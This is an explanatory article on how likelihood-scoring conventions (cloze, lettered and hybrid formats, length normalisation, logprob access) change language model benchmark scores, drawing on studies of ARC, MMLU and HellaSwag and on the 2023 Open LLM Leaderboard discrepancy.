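# How likelihood scoring conventions change language model evaluation outcomes

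## How a language model's probabilities become a test score

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a passage, it computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its replies one piece at a time, picking each based on these probabilities. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. One of the best known, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), covers 57 subjects and offers four possible answers to every question.

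When a language model takes a multiple-choice test, the evaluator must decide what counts as its answer. In likelihood scoring, the evaluator reads off the probability that the model gives to each candidate answer and treats the most probable one as the model's choice. There are several ways to do this, and they can produce different scores. In the tests for Hugging Face's 2023 post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% on MMLU under one program and 48.8% under another.

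### Tokens and log-likelihood

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one.

The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of everything before it. Suppose that a model has read a question and that the evaluator wants to know how probable a certain three-token answer is. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.5, the second (given the first) 0.2, and the third (given the first two) 0.1. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. Products of this kind soon become too small for a computer to handle reliably, so evaluators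 add logarithms instead. The natural logarithms of the three numbers are −0.693, −1.609 and −2.303, and their sum is −4.605. That sum is the log-likelihood of the answer. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* of *m* tokens, the general formula is

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Log-likelihoods are negative, and a value closer to zero means the text is more probable. Each token's probability is at most one, so its logarithm is at most zero, and adding a token can never raise the total. Even a very likely fourth token, with a probability of 0.8, would lower the log-likelihood of the answer above from −4.605 to −4.828. Longer answers therefore tend to score lower whether or not they are true, and many evaluators try to correct for this by dividing the log-likelihood by the answer's length.

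### One question through a harness

The software that builds the prompts, queries the model and computes the scores is called a harness. One widely used harness is the LM Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research laboratory. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, by its developers (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), describes the procedure in detail, partly because so much of it had been shared only informally.

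The harness has a short configuration file for each benchmark. The file for ARC, a set of school science questions, specifies a prompt template, the list of texts to score, the position of the correct text in that list, and the measure to report. Hugging Face uses an MMLU question about how glucose gets into a muscle cell as an example. The ARC template would turn it into a prompt containing "Question:", the question itself and, on a new line, "Answer:", without the four answer options.

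The harness makes four queries, one for each option. In each query, it appends the option to the prompt and runs the model on the combined text. A model of this type computes its predictions for all positions at once, so a single run yields the log-probability of every token in the option. The harness adds these to get the option's log-likelihood. According to the LM Evaluation Harness documentation, each query returns this log-likelihood and a yes-or-no value for whether the model would have produced exactly the same text by picking the most probable token at every step.

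The space between the prompt and the option also needs care. Tokenizers often attach a space to the word that follows it, so a prompt that ends in a space can produce a token sequence that was rare in the model's training data. Biderman and colleagues avoid most of this problem by moving the space to the start of the option.

The figures in the following table are invented, but they are of a realistic kind.

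| Option | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| via protein transporters called GLUT4 (correct) | −14.2 |
| only in the presence of insulin | −11.8 |
| via hexokinase | −9.6 |
| via monocarbylic acid transporters | −21.3 |

The highest figure is −9.6, so the harness records "via hexokinase" as the model's answer and marks the question wrong. The correct option scores 4.6 lower, so the model gives hexokinase about a hundred times the probability of GLUT4. Hexokinase is also the shortest option. We cannot tell from these numbers alone whether the error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge of physiology or merely from the option's short length.

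The harness repeats the procedure for every question, and the model's accuracy is the share of questions marked correct. The official MMLU script averages over all questions, but Biderman and colleagues point out that scoring each of the 57 subjects separately and averaging those scores instead changes the result by several percentage points.

Accuracy needs to be compared with the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% for a test with four options per question. On a test of 1,000 such questions, a random guesser will score between about 22% and 28% 95% of the time, so a score in that range can't be distinguished from guessing, even if the model knows some of the answers. On the easier part of ARC, Biderman and colleagues scored GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from EleutherAI, at 72.4% when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts. When they listed the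 options with letters in the prompt and compared the probabilities of the letters, the same model scored 26.5%. From the texts that the model wrote, they concluded that it was failing to follow the lettered format. They add that if that format had been the standard when the model came out, researchers might well have blamed its training data and wasted many hours of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

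### Base models, instruction-tuned models and shots

GPT-NeoX-20B is a base model, meaning that its developers trained it only to predict text. Most models that the public uses are instruction-tuned, which means that after this initial training, their developers trained them further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The difference matters a great deal for testing because an instruction-tuned model will normally answer a question, while a base model continues the text with whatever its training makes probable. That may be an answer, a second question, or a paragraph resembling a web forum post.

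Evaluators can steer a base model by placing worked examples, called "shots", before the question, each with its answer filled in. MMLU is usually run as a five-shot test, with five examples in every prompt. The shots don't change the model itself, but they make the text more likely to continue in the same pattern. Hugging Face illustrates the need for them with a hypothetical model that is given a question with four lettered options and whose most probable next token is "Zygote". Under likelihood scoring, the model can still get the point, because the evaluator compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D. If the evaluator has the model generate its answer instead, the model writes "Zygote" and gets no point.

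### Four decisions

Four decisions turn a list of questions into a score, and the evaluator could have taken each of them differently for the glucose question.

One choice is whether the prompt lists the answer options. In the run above it did not, and the harness scored each option as a continuation of the bare question, which is called cloze scoring. If the prompt lists all four options, each with a letter, the evaluator must also choose which text to score. Lettered scoring compares the probabilities of the letters alone, while hybrid scoring compares the probabilities of the options' full texts. For MMLU, the EleutherAI harness in early 2023 instead scored the letter and the text together as one string.

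The evaluator must also decide what correction to apply, if any. The raw score is the uncorrected log-likelihood. A length-normalized score divides it by the number of tokens, characters or bytes in the option. A pointwise mutual information (PMI) score subtracts the log-likelihood of the same option after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:", which leaves the effect of the question. The evaluator can also use generated-answer scoring, in which the model writes a reply and a rule or a second model extracts the choice from it, instead of comparing probabilities.

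Switching between these conventions is easy. In the current version of the LM Evaluation Harness, one setting generates lettered prompts, and a suffix on the task name changes the format at run time. Two people can therefore run a benchmark of the same name on the same model with the same software and measure different things.

### Why evaluators turned to likelihoods

Likelihood scoring is appealing partly because of what Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem. A correct answer can be phrased in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two phrasings mean the same thing are language models, which are what the evaluator is trying to test. Multiple choice avoids this problem by fixing the possible answers in advance. Likelihood scoring also removes the reply, so there is no text to interpret and no need for a rule to find the answer in it. It involves no random sampling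 either, so the same model, prompt and software should give the same score every time, apart from tiny differences in computer arithmetic.

Likelihood scoring also suited the models of the time. Base models and small models answer unreliably in free text, but the probabilities they assign can still favour the right option, so an evaluator can rank them long before they can write usable replies. Biderman and colleagues trace the standard method to the 2020 paper in which Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a base model. They note that the method appears only in an appendix to that paper, and that later researchers added adjustments which became common practice without anyone properly documenting them.

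The main argument against likelihood scoring is that hardly anyone uses a language model this way, since people read what a model writes. Biderman and colleagues accept that written answers are probably the better guide to performance in practice, and they cite work by Lyu and colleagues (2024) in which likelihood scores and written answers to multiple-choice questions did not agree. Biderman and colleagues mostly limit their defence of likelihood scoring to weaker models and base models, which seems about right.

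### Access to probabilities in 2026

Cloze scoring requires the model's probabilities for a text that the evaluator supplies. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can compute these probabilities. Developers can therefore use the method to test their own base models and checkpoints (copies saved during training), and anyone can use it on open-weight models, whose weights are free to download, or on compressed versions of them. The probabilities are much harder to get for closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a company's programming interface, or API. For this reason, the likelihood-based test in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) applies mainly to open-weight models. Evaluators of closed models can instead ask the question in words or sample many replies and count them,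 but they lose the efficiency of a single run.

Some APIs return log-probabilities, or "logprobs", only for the tokens the model writes and a short list of the most likely alternatives at each step. Because of this limit, *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) could not score its own texts with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It instead used yes-or-no questions and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the reply. With one wording, it had to discard five cases because "yes" or "no" was missing from the list. Such a list is often enough to compare the letters A to D, but not to calculate the log-likelihood of a whole given sentence. The LM Evaluation Harness therefore supports likelihood tasks only on completion endpoints, which continue a raw text, and not on chat endpoints, which take messages and return a reply.

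Many APIs return no logprobs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent a request to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned logprobs, for between 5 and 20 tokens per position.

Among the large closed developers the trend is towards less access:

- OpenAI: under the instructions in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out requests for logprobs unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do.
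- Google: the company promoted logprobs for its Gemini models in 2025 with Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. In 2026 J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum why they had disappeared, and the reply was that this was intended for all 3.X models. A forum reply is thin evidence by itself, but users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quote an error message from Google's own system to the same effect.
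- Anthropic: the layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models run on Claude ignores any request for logprobs and always returns the field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys APIs and reports that, in several model families, methods that depend on logprobs no longer work on the newest release. Outside evaluators must score these models on the text they generate. When a table compares such a score with an open base model's likelihood score, the gap reflects the difference in scoring method as well as the difference between the models.

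## Deciding whether the model sees the answer options

An evaluator who can read a model's probabilities first has to decide whether the prompt will list the answer options. This choice can change the score on the same questions by 30 percentage points or more, and developers have often published scores without stating whether their prompts listed the options.

### One question in three formats

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, uses this example from the easier part of ARC: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

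| Format | What follows the question in the prompt | Texts that the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | "Answer:" | basalt / iron / magma / quartz |
| Lettered | "A. basalt", "B. iron", "C. magma", "D. quartz", then "Answer:" | A / B / C / D |
| Hybrid | "basalt", "iron", "magma", "quartz", then "Answer:" | basalt / iron / magma / quartz |

The hybrid row follows *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), which lists the options without letters.

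Cloze scoring shows the model each option separately, so options that refer to the others, such as "none of the above", make no sense.

Lettered scoring needs one run instead of four, and the model can compare the options with each other. But the model has to both settle on iron and connect iron with the letter B. Hybrid scoring removes the second step. It also makes option length matter less because, as Gu and colleagues explain, once the first few tokens have identified which of the listed options is coming, the remaining tokens have a probability near one. They add that hybrid scores usually fall between cloze and lettered scores.

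### Tying a letter to its content

Many models can't connect an answer with its letter. One test question in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. The prompt contains the answer, so a model that picks the wrong letter has a problem with the format rather than a lack of knowledge.

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, named this skill symbol binding. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, and the most probable letter was A, for pizza. When they reversed the order, the most probable letter was still A, which now stood for French beans.

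To measure the skill, they gave a model each question with its options in every order and recorded which option it chose each time. The score is the share of orders that produced the model's most frequent choice. Four options can appear in 24 orders. A model that always answers A will choose each option in six of them, so it scores 25%, the lowest possible result. A model that always chooses the same option scores 100%, even if that option is wrong.

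On 100 questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Codex and the larger version of InstructGPT were far more consistent, and GPT-3 scored about half as high as they did. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 further on computer code to make Codex, and on following instructions to make InstructGPT. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on code may help because programs constantly refer to items by a label or a position in a list, though a smaller model trained on code did no better than GPT-2.

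The difference also appeared in accuracy. On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 scored 57.4% with the best form of cloze scoring and 41.4% with letters, while Codex scored 65.6% and 83.0%. The measured gain from Codex's extra training was therefore about 8 points with cloze scoring and 42 with letters.

Robinson and colleagues then ran Codex on 20 datasets. With several worked examples in the prompt, Codex scored higher with letters than with cloze scoring on all but four, by an average of 9.7 points. They tried three ways of correcting the probabilities for cloze scoring and kept the best for each dataset, which favored cloze scoring, but they had also picked a model that handles letters well.

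A further experiment helps to explain the gap. Randomly changing the capitalisation of the options lowered cloze scores by an average of 12.4 points and lettered scores by only 1.3. A cloze score depends on both how well a text answers the question and how ordinary it looks as English. A line of Shakespeare, for example, may be the right answer and still be improbable text. Scoring letters largely avoids this problem because the evaluator never scores the wording of the option.

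### Borchmann's ARC study

Other questions can't be answered without their options. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) gives the example "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" with "puppy" as one option. "Puppy" is correct if the alternatives are a chicken and a lizard, and wrong if they are a horse and an elephant. A model that sees only the question and "puppy" lacks the information to determine whether the answer is correct.

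Borchmann estimates that 21% of the questions in ARC-Easy and 31% of those in ARC-Challenge are of this kind. ARC-Challenge is the harder part of the benchmark, made up of questions that simple retrieval and word-association programs had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o produced the estimate by sorting the questions in batches of 20 after reading some worked examples. Those examples set a loose standard, so the true shares may well be lower. One of them counts a question about which factor is most likely to make a rabbit population grow, although a model could reasonably favour the right factor without seeing the wrong ones.

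Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on ARC-Challenge with the options hidden and 93% with them shown. Questions that can't be answered without their options probably don't account for the whole 29-point rise. If the model had guessed on these questions, which make up 31% of the total, and then got them all right once it saw the options, its score would have risen by only about 23 points. Showing the options also helped much more on ARC-Challenge than on ARC-Easy, and the gap between the scores on the two sets shrank by up to a factor of six. Much of the apparent difficulty of ARC-Challenge came from how evaluators asked the questions.

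Borchmann ran twelve base models both ways. These are six of them, with accuracy in percent:

| Model | Published by developer | Options hidden | Options shown | Borchmann's label for the published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | 56.0 | 55.6 | 70.2 | hidden |
| Qwen 14B | 84.4 | 47.3 | 86.6 | shown |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4 | 57.4 | 79.6 | hidden |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9 | 64.2 | 91.3 | shown |
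| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 65.8 | 90.0 | hidden |
| DeepSeek 67B | 59.0 | 60.1 | 84.6 | shown |

The first two rows contain a ranking reversal, meaning that two models change places when only the evaluation convention changes. Qwen 14B trails Llama 65B by 8.3 points with the options hidden and leads it by 16.4 points with the options shown. In the developers' published figures, Qwen leads by 28.4 points, more than in either format, because the two developers used different formats.

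The same thing can happen within one family of models. Meta's published score rose from 57.4% for Llama 2 70B to 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, an apparent gain of 35.5 points. Borchmann measured a gain of 6.8 points with the options hidden and 11.7 with them shown, so most of the published improvement came from the change of format.

Developers rarely described their setup, so Borchmann inferred it by running each model in both formats and seeing which result was closer to the published score. This is reasonable when the two results are 20 points apart, since few other changes to a prompt would affect ARC-Challenge scores that much. It works less well for Gemma 2 27B, whose published score is more than five points from the nearer result. The label for DeepSeek 67B doesn't fit the figures. Its published score of 59.0% is close to the 60.1% that Borchmann measured with the options hidden and far from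 the 84.6% with them shown, so by this method the label should be "hidden". This looks like a slip in the table, and it doesn't affect the measured scores.

The format also matters for comparisons with people, because human test-takers see the options. On OpenBookQA, showing the options raised Llama 3.1 70B from 48% to 89%, and Qwen 2.5 72B reached 96%, above the human figure of 92%. With the options hidden, strong models scored about 30 points below people on Social IQa, a test about everyday social situations. Researchers had cited that gap as a sign that language models lack social common sense, but it shrank to about five points for the best models when the options were shown.

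### Published scores under six setups

Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge scores from six sources: Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the papers that introduced Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Falcon and OLMo, and Meta's model card for Llama 3. The figures for three of the models (in percent) show that a score means little without details of how it was measured.

| Source | Format | Worked examples | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
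|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | cloze | 25 | 53.1 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama 2 paper | cloze | 0 | 45.9 | 49.4 | – |
| Mistral 7B paper | probably cloze | 0 | 43.2 | 48.8 | – |
| Falcon paper | cloze | 0 | 45.9 | 49.4 | – |
| OLMo paper | cloze | 0 | 48.5 | – | – |
| Llama 3 model card | lettered | 25 | 53.7 | 67.6 | 78.6 |

Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B have nearly the same score on the leaderboard but are 11 points apart on Meta's model card, even though both tests would be labeled 25-shot ARC-Challenge. Scores in the cloze rows also differ from one another, partly because the number of examples varies and partly because the correction for option length does.

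To separate the effect of format from everything else, Gu and colleagues ran 15 base models in both formats with the same five examples. Some of their ARC-Challenge results, in percent:

| Model | Cloze | Lettered |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.7B | 44.6 | 26.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 49.7 | 27.2 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.2 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.1 | 79.3 |
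| Llama 3 70B | 69.0 | 93.7 |

Eight of the 15 models scored between 24% and 28% with letters, about what guessing would give, but between 31% and 50% with cloze scoring. An evaluator who used only letters would have concluded that Pythia-6.7B and Falcon-7B could answer science questions no better than chance, and could not have ranked them. Among the strong models, cloze scoring hides the differences. Llama 3 8B leads Llama 2 13B by less than one point with cloze scoring and by 12 points with letters. Llama 3 70B gets 31% of the questions wrong with cloze scoring and only 6.3% wrong with letters.

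A single model can move from one group to the other during training. Gu and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B-0424, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, on MMLU. Early in training, its cloze score climbed while its lettered score stayed at chance. After about 400 billion tokens, the lettered score began to rise, and it ended well above the cloze score, which had levelled off. The early rise in the cloze score shows that the model was already gaining knowledge while its lettered score was at chance, so the later rise in the lettered score came at least partly from learning to use the letters. Judging by the lettered score alone, the model would have appeared to learn nothing for a long time and then improve quickly.

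### When hiding the options works better

Besides weak models, another reason to hide the options is that some tests ask for the natural continuation of a passage. Cloze scoring suits these tests because base models continue text. The usual example is HellaSwag, which offers four possible endings to a short description of an everyday activity.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large Stanford comparison known as HELM, tested six models with the answer options presented either jointly in one prompt or separately, one per query. Separate presentation is cloze scoring, and HELM tested it with and without a PMI correction. On HellaSwag, Meta's OPT 175B scored 79.1% with separate presentation, 54.8% with the correction, and 30.2% with joint presentation, not far above chance. The three methods ranked in the same order for all six models.

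Newer models show the same pattern on average. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without worked examples:

| Benchmark | Cloze, average % | Lettered, average % |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.5 | 77.8 |
| MMLU | 40.1 | 63.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.9 | 73.5 |
| HellaSwag | 70.8 | 34.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 78.0 | 60.3 |
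| WinoGrande (filling a gap in a sentence) | 65.6 | 58.1 |

Lee and colleagues attribute this to the nature of the tasks, but their detailed results suggest that much of it comes from models being poor at the lettered format. The base version of Mistral Small 24B scored 25.2% on HellaSwag with letters and no examples. It scored 74.6% with one worked example and 82.0% with ten, almost level with its cloze score of 82.8%. The instruction-tuned version, without examples, scored 86.3% with letters and 80.7% with cloze scoring. In the extended results of Gu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B, a base model, reached 97.5% on HellaSwag with letters, well above the best cloze score in their tables. So the fact that a task is sentence completion is a good reason to hide the options from a base model that gets no examples, but a weak reason to hide them from the best models.

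Another advantage of cloze scoring, for models of any strength, is that the order of the options can't affect the result, because the model never sees them together. When the model chooses between lettered options, their order can affect the result, and some models favour a particular letter or position in the list whatever the question is.

Hiding the options also removes some clues, because a model that sees all four may be able to guess the intended answer without using the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) measures this on legal questions in Ukrainian by giving models only the options. GPT-5.6 reached about 55% of the accuracy it had with the full question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 46%, while Amazon's Nova Pro stayed at chance. Changing the wording of the prompt or the labels on the options made little difference. Some of what a strong model gains from seeing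 the options may therefore come from spotting the odd one out. Cloze scoring prevents the model from comparing the options, though a correct option can still score highest because its wording is more natural.

Borchmann recommends showing the options on most question-answering tests, despite acknowledging the risks from their order and from patterns in them. That seems right for capable models. The exceptions in the study are fill-in-the-gap and sentence-completion tests such as HellaSwag, and yes-or-no questions, where seeing both options adds nothing.

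### Keeping the better of two scores

Since weak models need cloze scoring and strong ones do better with answer letters, Gu and colleagues propose running every model both ways on every benchmark and keeping the higher score. Under this rule, Falcon-7B gets 49.7% on ARC-Challenge with cloze scoring instead of a near-chance 27.2% with letters, and Llama 3 70B gets 93.7% with letters instead of 69.0% with cloze scoring.

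The rule works less well for comparing two models near the crossover, because it can match one model's lettered score against the other's cloze score. Under the rule, StableLM2-1.6B scores 50.6% with letters and Falcon-7B scores 49.7% with cloze scoring, so they look about equal. When both models are scored the same way, Falcon leads by 2.4 points with cloze scoring and StableLM2 leads by 23.4 with letters. On ARC, the mismatch also puts Falcon at a disadvantage, because some questions make little sense without their options.

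The size of a gap is just as hard to interpret. Llama 2 13B beats Llama 2 7B by 13.1 points under the rule of taking the higher score, by 2.0 points with cloze scoring and by 14.7 with letters. If these were two checkpoints of one model, the rule would show a steep improvement, and an evaluator couldn't tell how much came from knowledge and how much from a new ability to use letters. The rule also slightly favours lucky results. This matters only when the two scores are close, since the standard error of a score near 50% on ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions is about 1.5 points.

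*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a 2022 Stanford paper, reports the same difficulty. With separate presentation, OPT 175B and an early 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic score 44.6% and 44.4% on OpenBookQA. With joint presentation, OPT falls to 30.9% and the Anthropic model rises to 69.6%. If each model gets its best method, the Anthropic model still leads, but by less. The paper concludes that it isn't clear whether using one method for all models is fair. The answer depends on the purpose of the test. A low score with joint presentation may not matter much to a developer who plans to train a base model further, because further training can teach the format, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to use the model as it is to choose from lists.

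Lee and colleagues object that keeping the better format for each benchmark reports the difference between formats without explaining it. They trained a small classifier to choose the format for each question, and report average gains of 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA over each model's better format. These gains may not be real, because according to the paper, the classifier's input includes "the index of the answer" along with the question and the options. If that means the position of the correct answer, the classifier can raise the score of a model that always picks the same letter by choosing lettered scoring when that letter is correct and cloze scoring otherwise.

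A rough calculation supports this suspicion. Llama 3.2 1B scores 62.7% on HellaSwag with cloze scoring and about 25% with letters, which is what a model that always picked the same letter would score. The trick would give it a score of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.627, or 72.0%, and the reported score is 71.8%. On PIQA, which has two options per question, the trick would give 88.3%, and the reported score is 88.4%.

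The safest course is to publish both scores for every model, as Gu and colleagues do in their appendix, and to compare models using scores from the same format. The higher score can then serve as a summary, as long as the evaluator states which format produced it.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Most of the models in these studies are from 2022 to 2024, and evaluators usually have the newest instruction-tuned models generate their answers. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday physical knowledge in more than 100 languages, uses cloze scoring for base models and generated answers for instruction-tuned ones. It recommends generated answers for most purposes.

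Cloze scoring is still common in research on base models. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it on seven benchmarks, including ARC and MMLU, on the grounds that base models usually need worked examples before they will produce option letters, whereas cloze scoring works without any. This is a sound reason for a study that compares versions of a small model, but the resulting ARC and MMLU scores can't be compared directly with scores from lettered options.

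Some evaluators now check their own results by running several formats. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), which examines models compressed to take up less memory, rescored every model at every compression level with both cloze and lettered scoring. It computed the cloze scores in three ways and ran the lettered version twice, once with the options in their original order and once in reverse.

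## Deciding which text is scored

When a prompt lists the answer options, the evaluator must choose whether to score the letter, the words of the option, or both after "Answer:". In 2023 this choice determined which of two leading open models scored higher on MMLU in a widely followed public ranking.

### Three programs for one benchmark

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard took its MMLU scores from the EleutherAI harness. The leaderboard placed the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-40B above Meta's LLaMA-65B, and users noticed that LLaMA's score was far below the one in Meta's paper. To find out why, Hugging Face ran eight base models through UC Berkeley's original MMLU code, Stanford's HELM, and the January 2023 version of the EleutherAI harness.

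All three prompts gave the question, listed the four options with their letters and ended with "Answer:". HELM and the harness also put "Question:" before the question. The harness added "Choices:" and left out an opening sentence naming the subject. Such differences usually have little effect. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) removed the subject name from the MMLU prompt, and the scores of its 11 models changed by at most 0.6 points.

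The programs differed much more in how they read the answer. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM had the model generate text and gave a point only if that text was the correct letter. The harness compared the log-likelihoods of the full answers. These are the scores of six of the models, in percent:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
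| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the original code and by 6.6 with HELM, but trails it by 3.9 with the harness. LLaMA-7B leads Falcon-7B by 9.7 points with the original code and trails it by 0.8 with the harness. That 0.8-point gap is effectively a tie, because each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points on MMLU's 14,042 questions. The harness also produces a narrower range of scores, from 33.3% to 52.7%, compared with 25.4% to 63.6% for the original code.

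The sources disagree about which text the harness scored. According to Hugging Face, it scored the letter followed by the answer text, as in "C. The second pharyngeal arch". A contributor to the harness gave a different account in the leaderboard forum discussion *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, with an example in which the original code scores "B" and the harness scores "4", the text of option B. Biderman and colleagues, who develop the harness, also describe its earlier versions as scoring the text without the letter. Their account is probably correct because they know the code.

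### One question under three rules

One of the MMLU questions that Hugging Face uses asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct option, A, is that it damaged support for the American model of political economy and capitalism. Option D is that it reduced global use of the dollar. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model's most probable next token is "The", with a probability of 0.30, and that its other figures are as follows (all of them invented):

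| Option | Probability of the letter | Log-probability of the letter | Log-likelihood of the text after the letter | Letter and text together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.22 | −1.51 | −1.20 | −2.71 |
| B | 0.08 | −2.53 | −1.10 | −3.63 |
| C | 0.10 | −2.30 | −1.15 | −3.45 |
| D | 0.15 | −1.90 | −0.50 | −2.40 |

The original code ignores "The" and compares only the four letters. A has the highest probability of the four, so the model gets the point. Under HELM's rule, the model gets no point because it writes "The", which isn't a letter.

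A program that scores the letter and text together picks D, which is wrong. The model can largely copy each text from the prompt, so each token lowers the score only slightly, but option A has twelve words and option D has eight. A's extra words lower its score enough to cancel its lead. If the program scores the text alone, the letters do not affect the score. All four options begin with "It", so the choice depends mainly on the second word: damaged, created, increased or reduced.

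HELM's rule is stricter than the original one because the correct letter must be the most probable of all tokens, not just of the four letters. With identical prompts, a model could therefore never score higher on HELM than on the original code. Yet Falcon-7B scored 2.4 points higher on HELM, and Falcon-40B scored 1.3 points higher. Something other than the scoring rule must have caused this, perhaps the "Question:" label or the order of the worked examples, which Hugging Face notes can vary between programs. For LLaMA-65B and LLaMA-30B, the two scores differ by only 0.1 points, which suggests that five worked examples were enough to make these models answer with a letter almost every time.

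The large gap is therefore between scoring letters and scoring texts. Biderman and colleagues later tested this choice by itself, with the same lettered prompt, no worked examples and a newer version of the harness. Accuracy on MMLU, in percent:

| Model | Letters scored | Option texts scored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 24.5 | 27.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.3 | 39.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.6 | 48.3 |
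| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.1 | 59.7 |

As in 2023, models that score near chance with answer letters do a little better with answer texts, while the strongest models do much better with letters. Mistral-7B leads Llama 2 7B by 17.3 points under one scoring method and 8.5 under the other.

### How the harness changed

Meta's paper mentioned custom prompts for MMLU but did not give them. The person who had implemented the test for that paper later posted the format in the forum discussion: the bare question, the four lettered options and "Answer:", with a blank line between worked examples. The harness contributor said that scoring the option's text was closer to normal practice in language research, and argued that the difference shouldn't matter, or that if it did, it would discredit the benchmarks. Hugging Face's figures refute another user's view that absolute scores were unimportant because every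 model got the same prompt and their relative order would not change.

The harness's developers then made two changes. The first, number 497, switched the scored text to the letters, as in the original code. EleutherAI's *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the harness's page on the benchmark, records this switch as version 1 of the task. The second, number 531, corrected how the harness split text into tokens. The contributor who made the switch to letters reported 46.9% for LLaMA-13B, the same as in Meta's paper, and 32.2% for LLaMA-7B, compared with 35.1% in the paper. Hugging Face later recomputed the leaderboard.

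In another forum thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported a score of 63.7% for LLaMA-65B with the corrected harness and credited the tokenization fix with an average gain of about 5 points for models based on LLaMA. LLaMA-65B had gained about 15 points, but the developers merged both changes at around the same time, so these figures can't separate the effect of the tokens from that of the letters.

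The thread also mentions a fourth program, which gave LLaMA-65B about 63% and Falcon-40B 49%. Like HELM, it used generated answers, but HELM had given Falcon 57.1%, so the result evidently depends on more than whether an evaluator scores generated letters.

For such decisions, Biderman and colleagues now follow any procedure that language model developers agree on. If there is none, they use a clear official implementation or, failing that, the practice of evaluators. They defer to developers because many don't let outsiders run their models, so anyone who wants a comparable score has to copy the developers' method. But this gives companies a large say in how their own models are tested. People can also game a fixed convention. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to match the separator tokens in the version of the harness that the leaderboard used.

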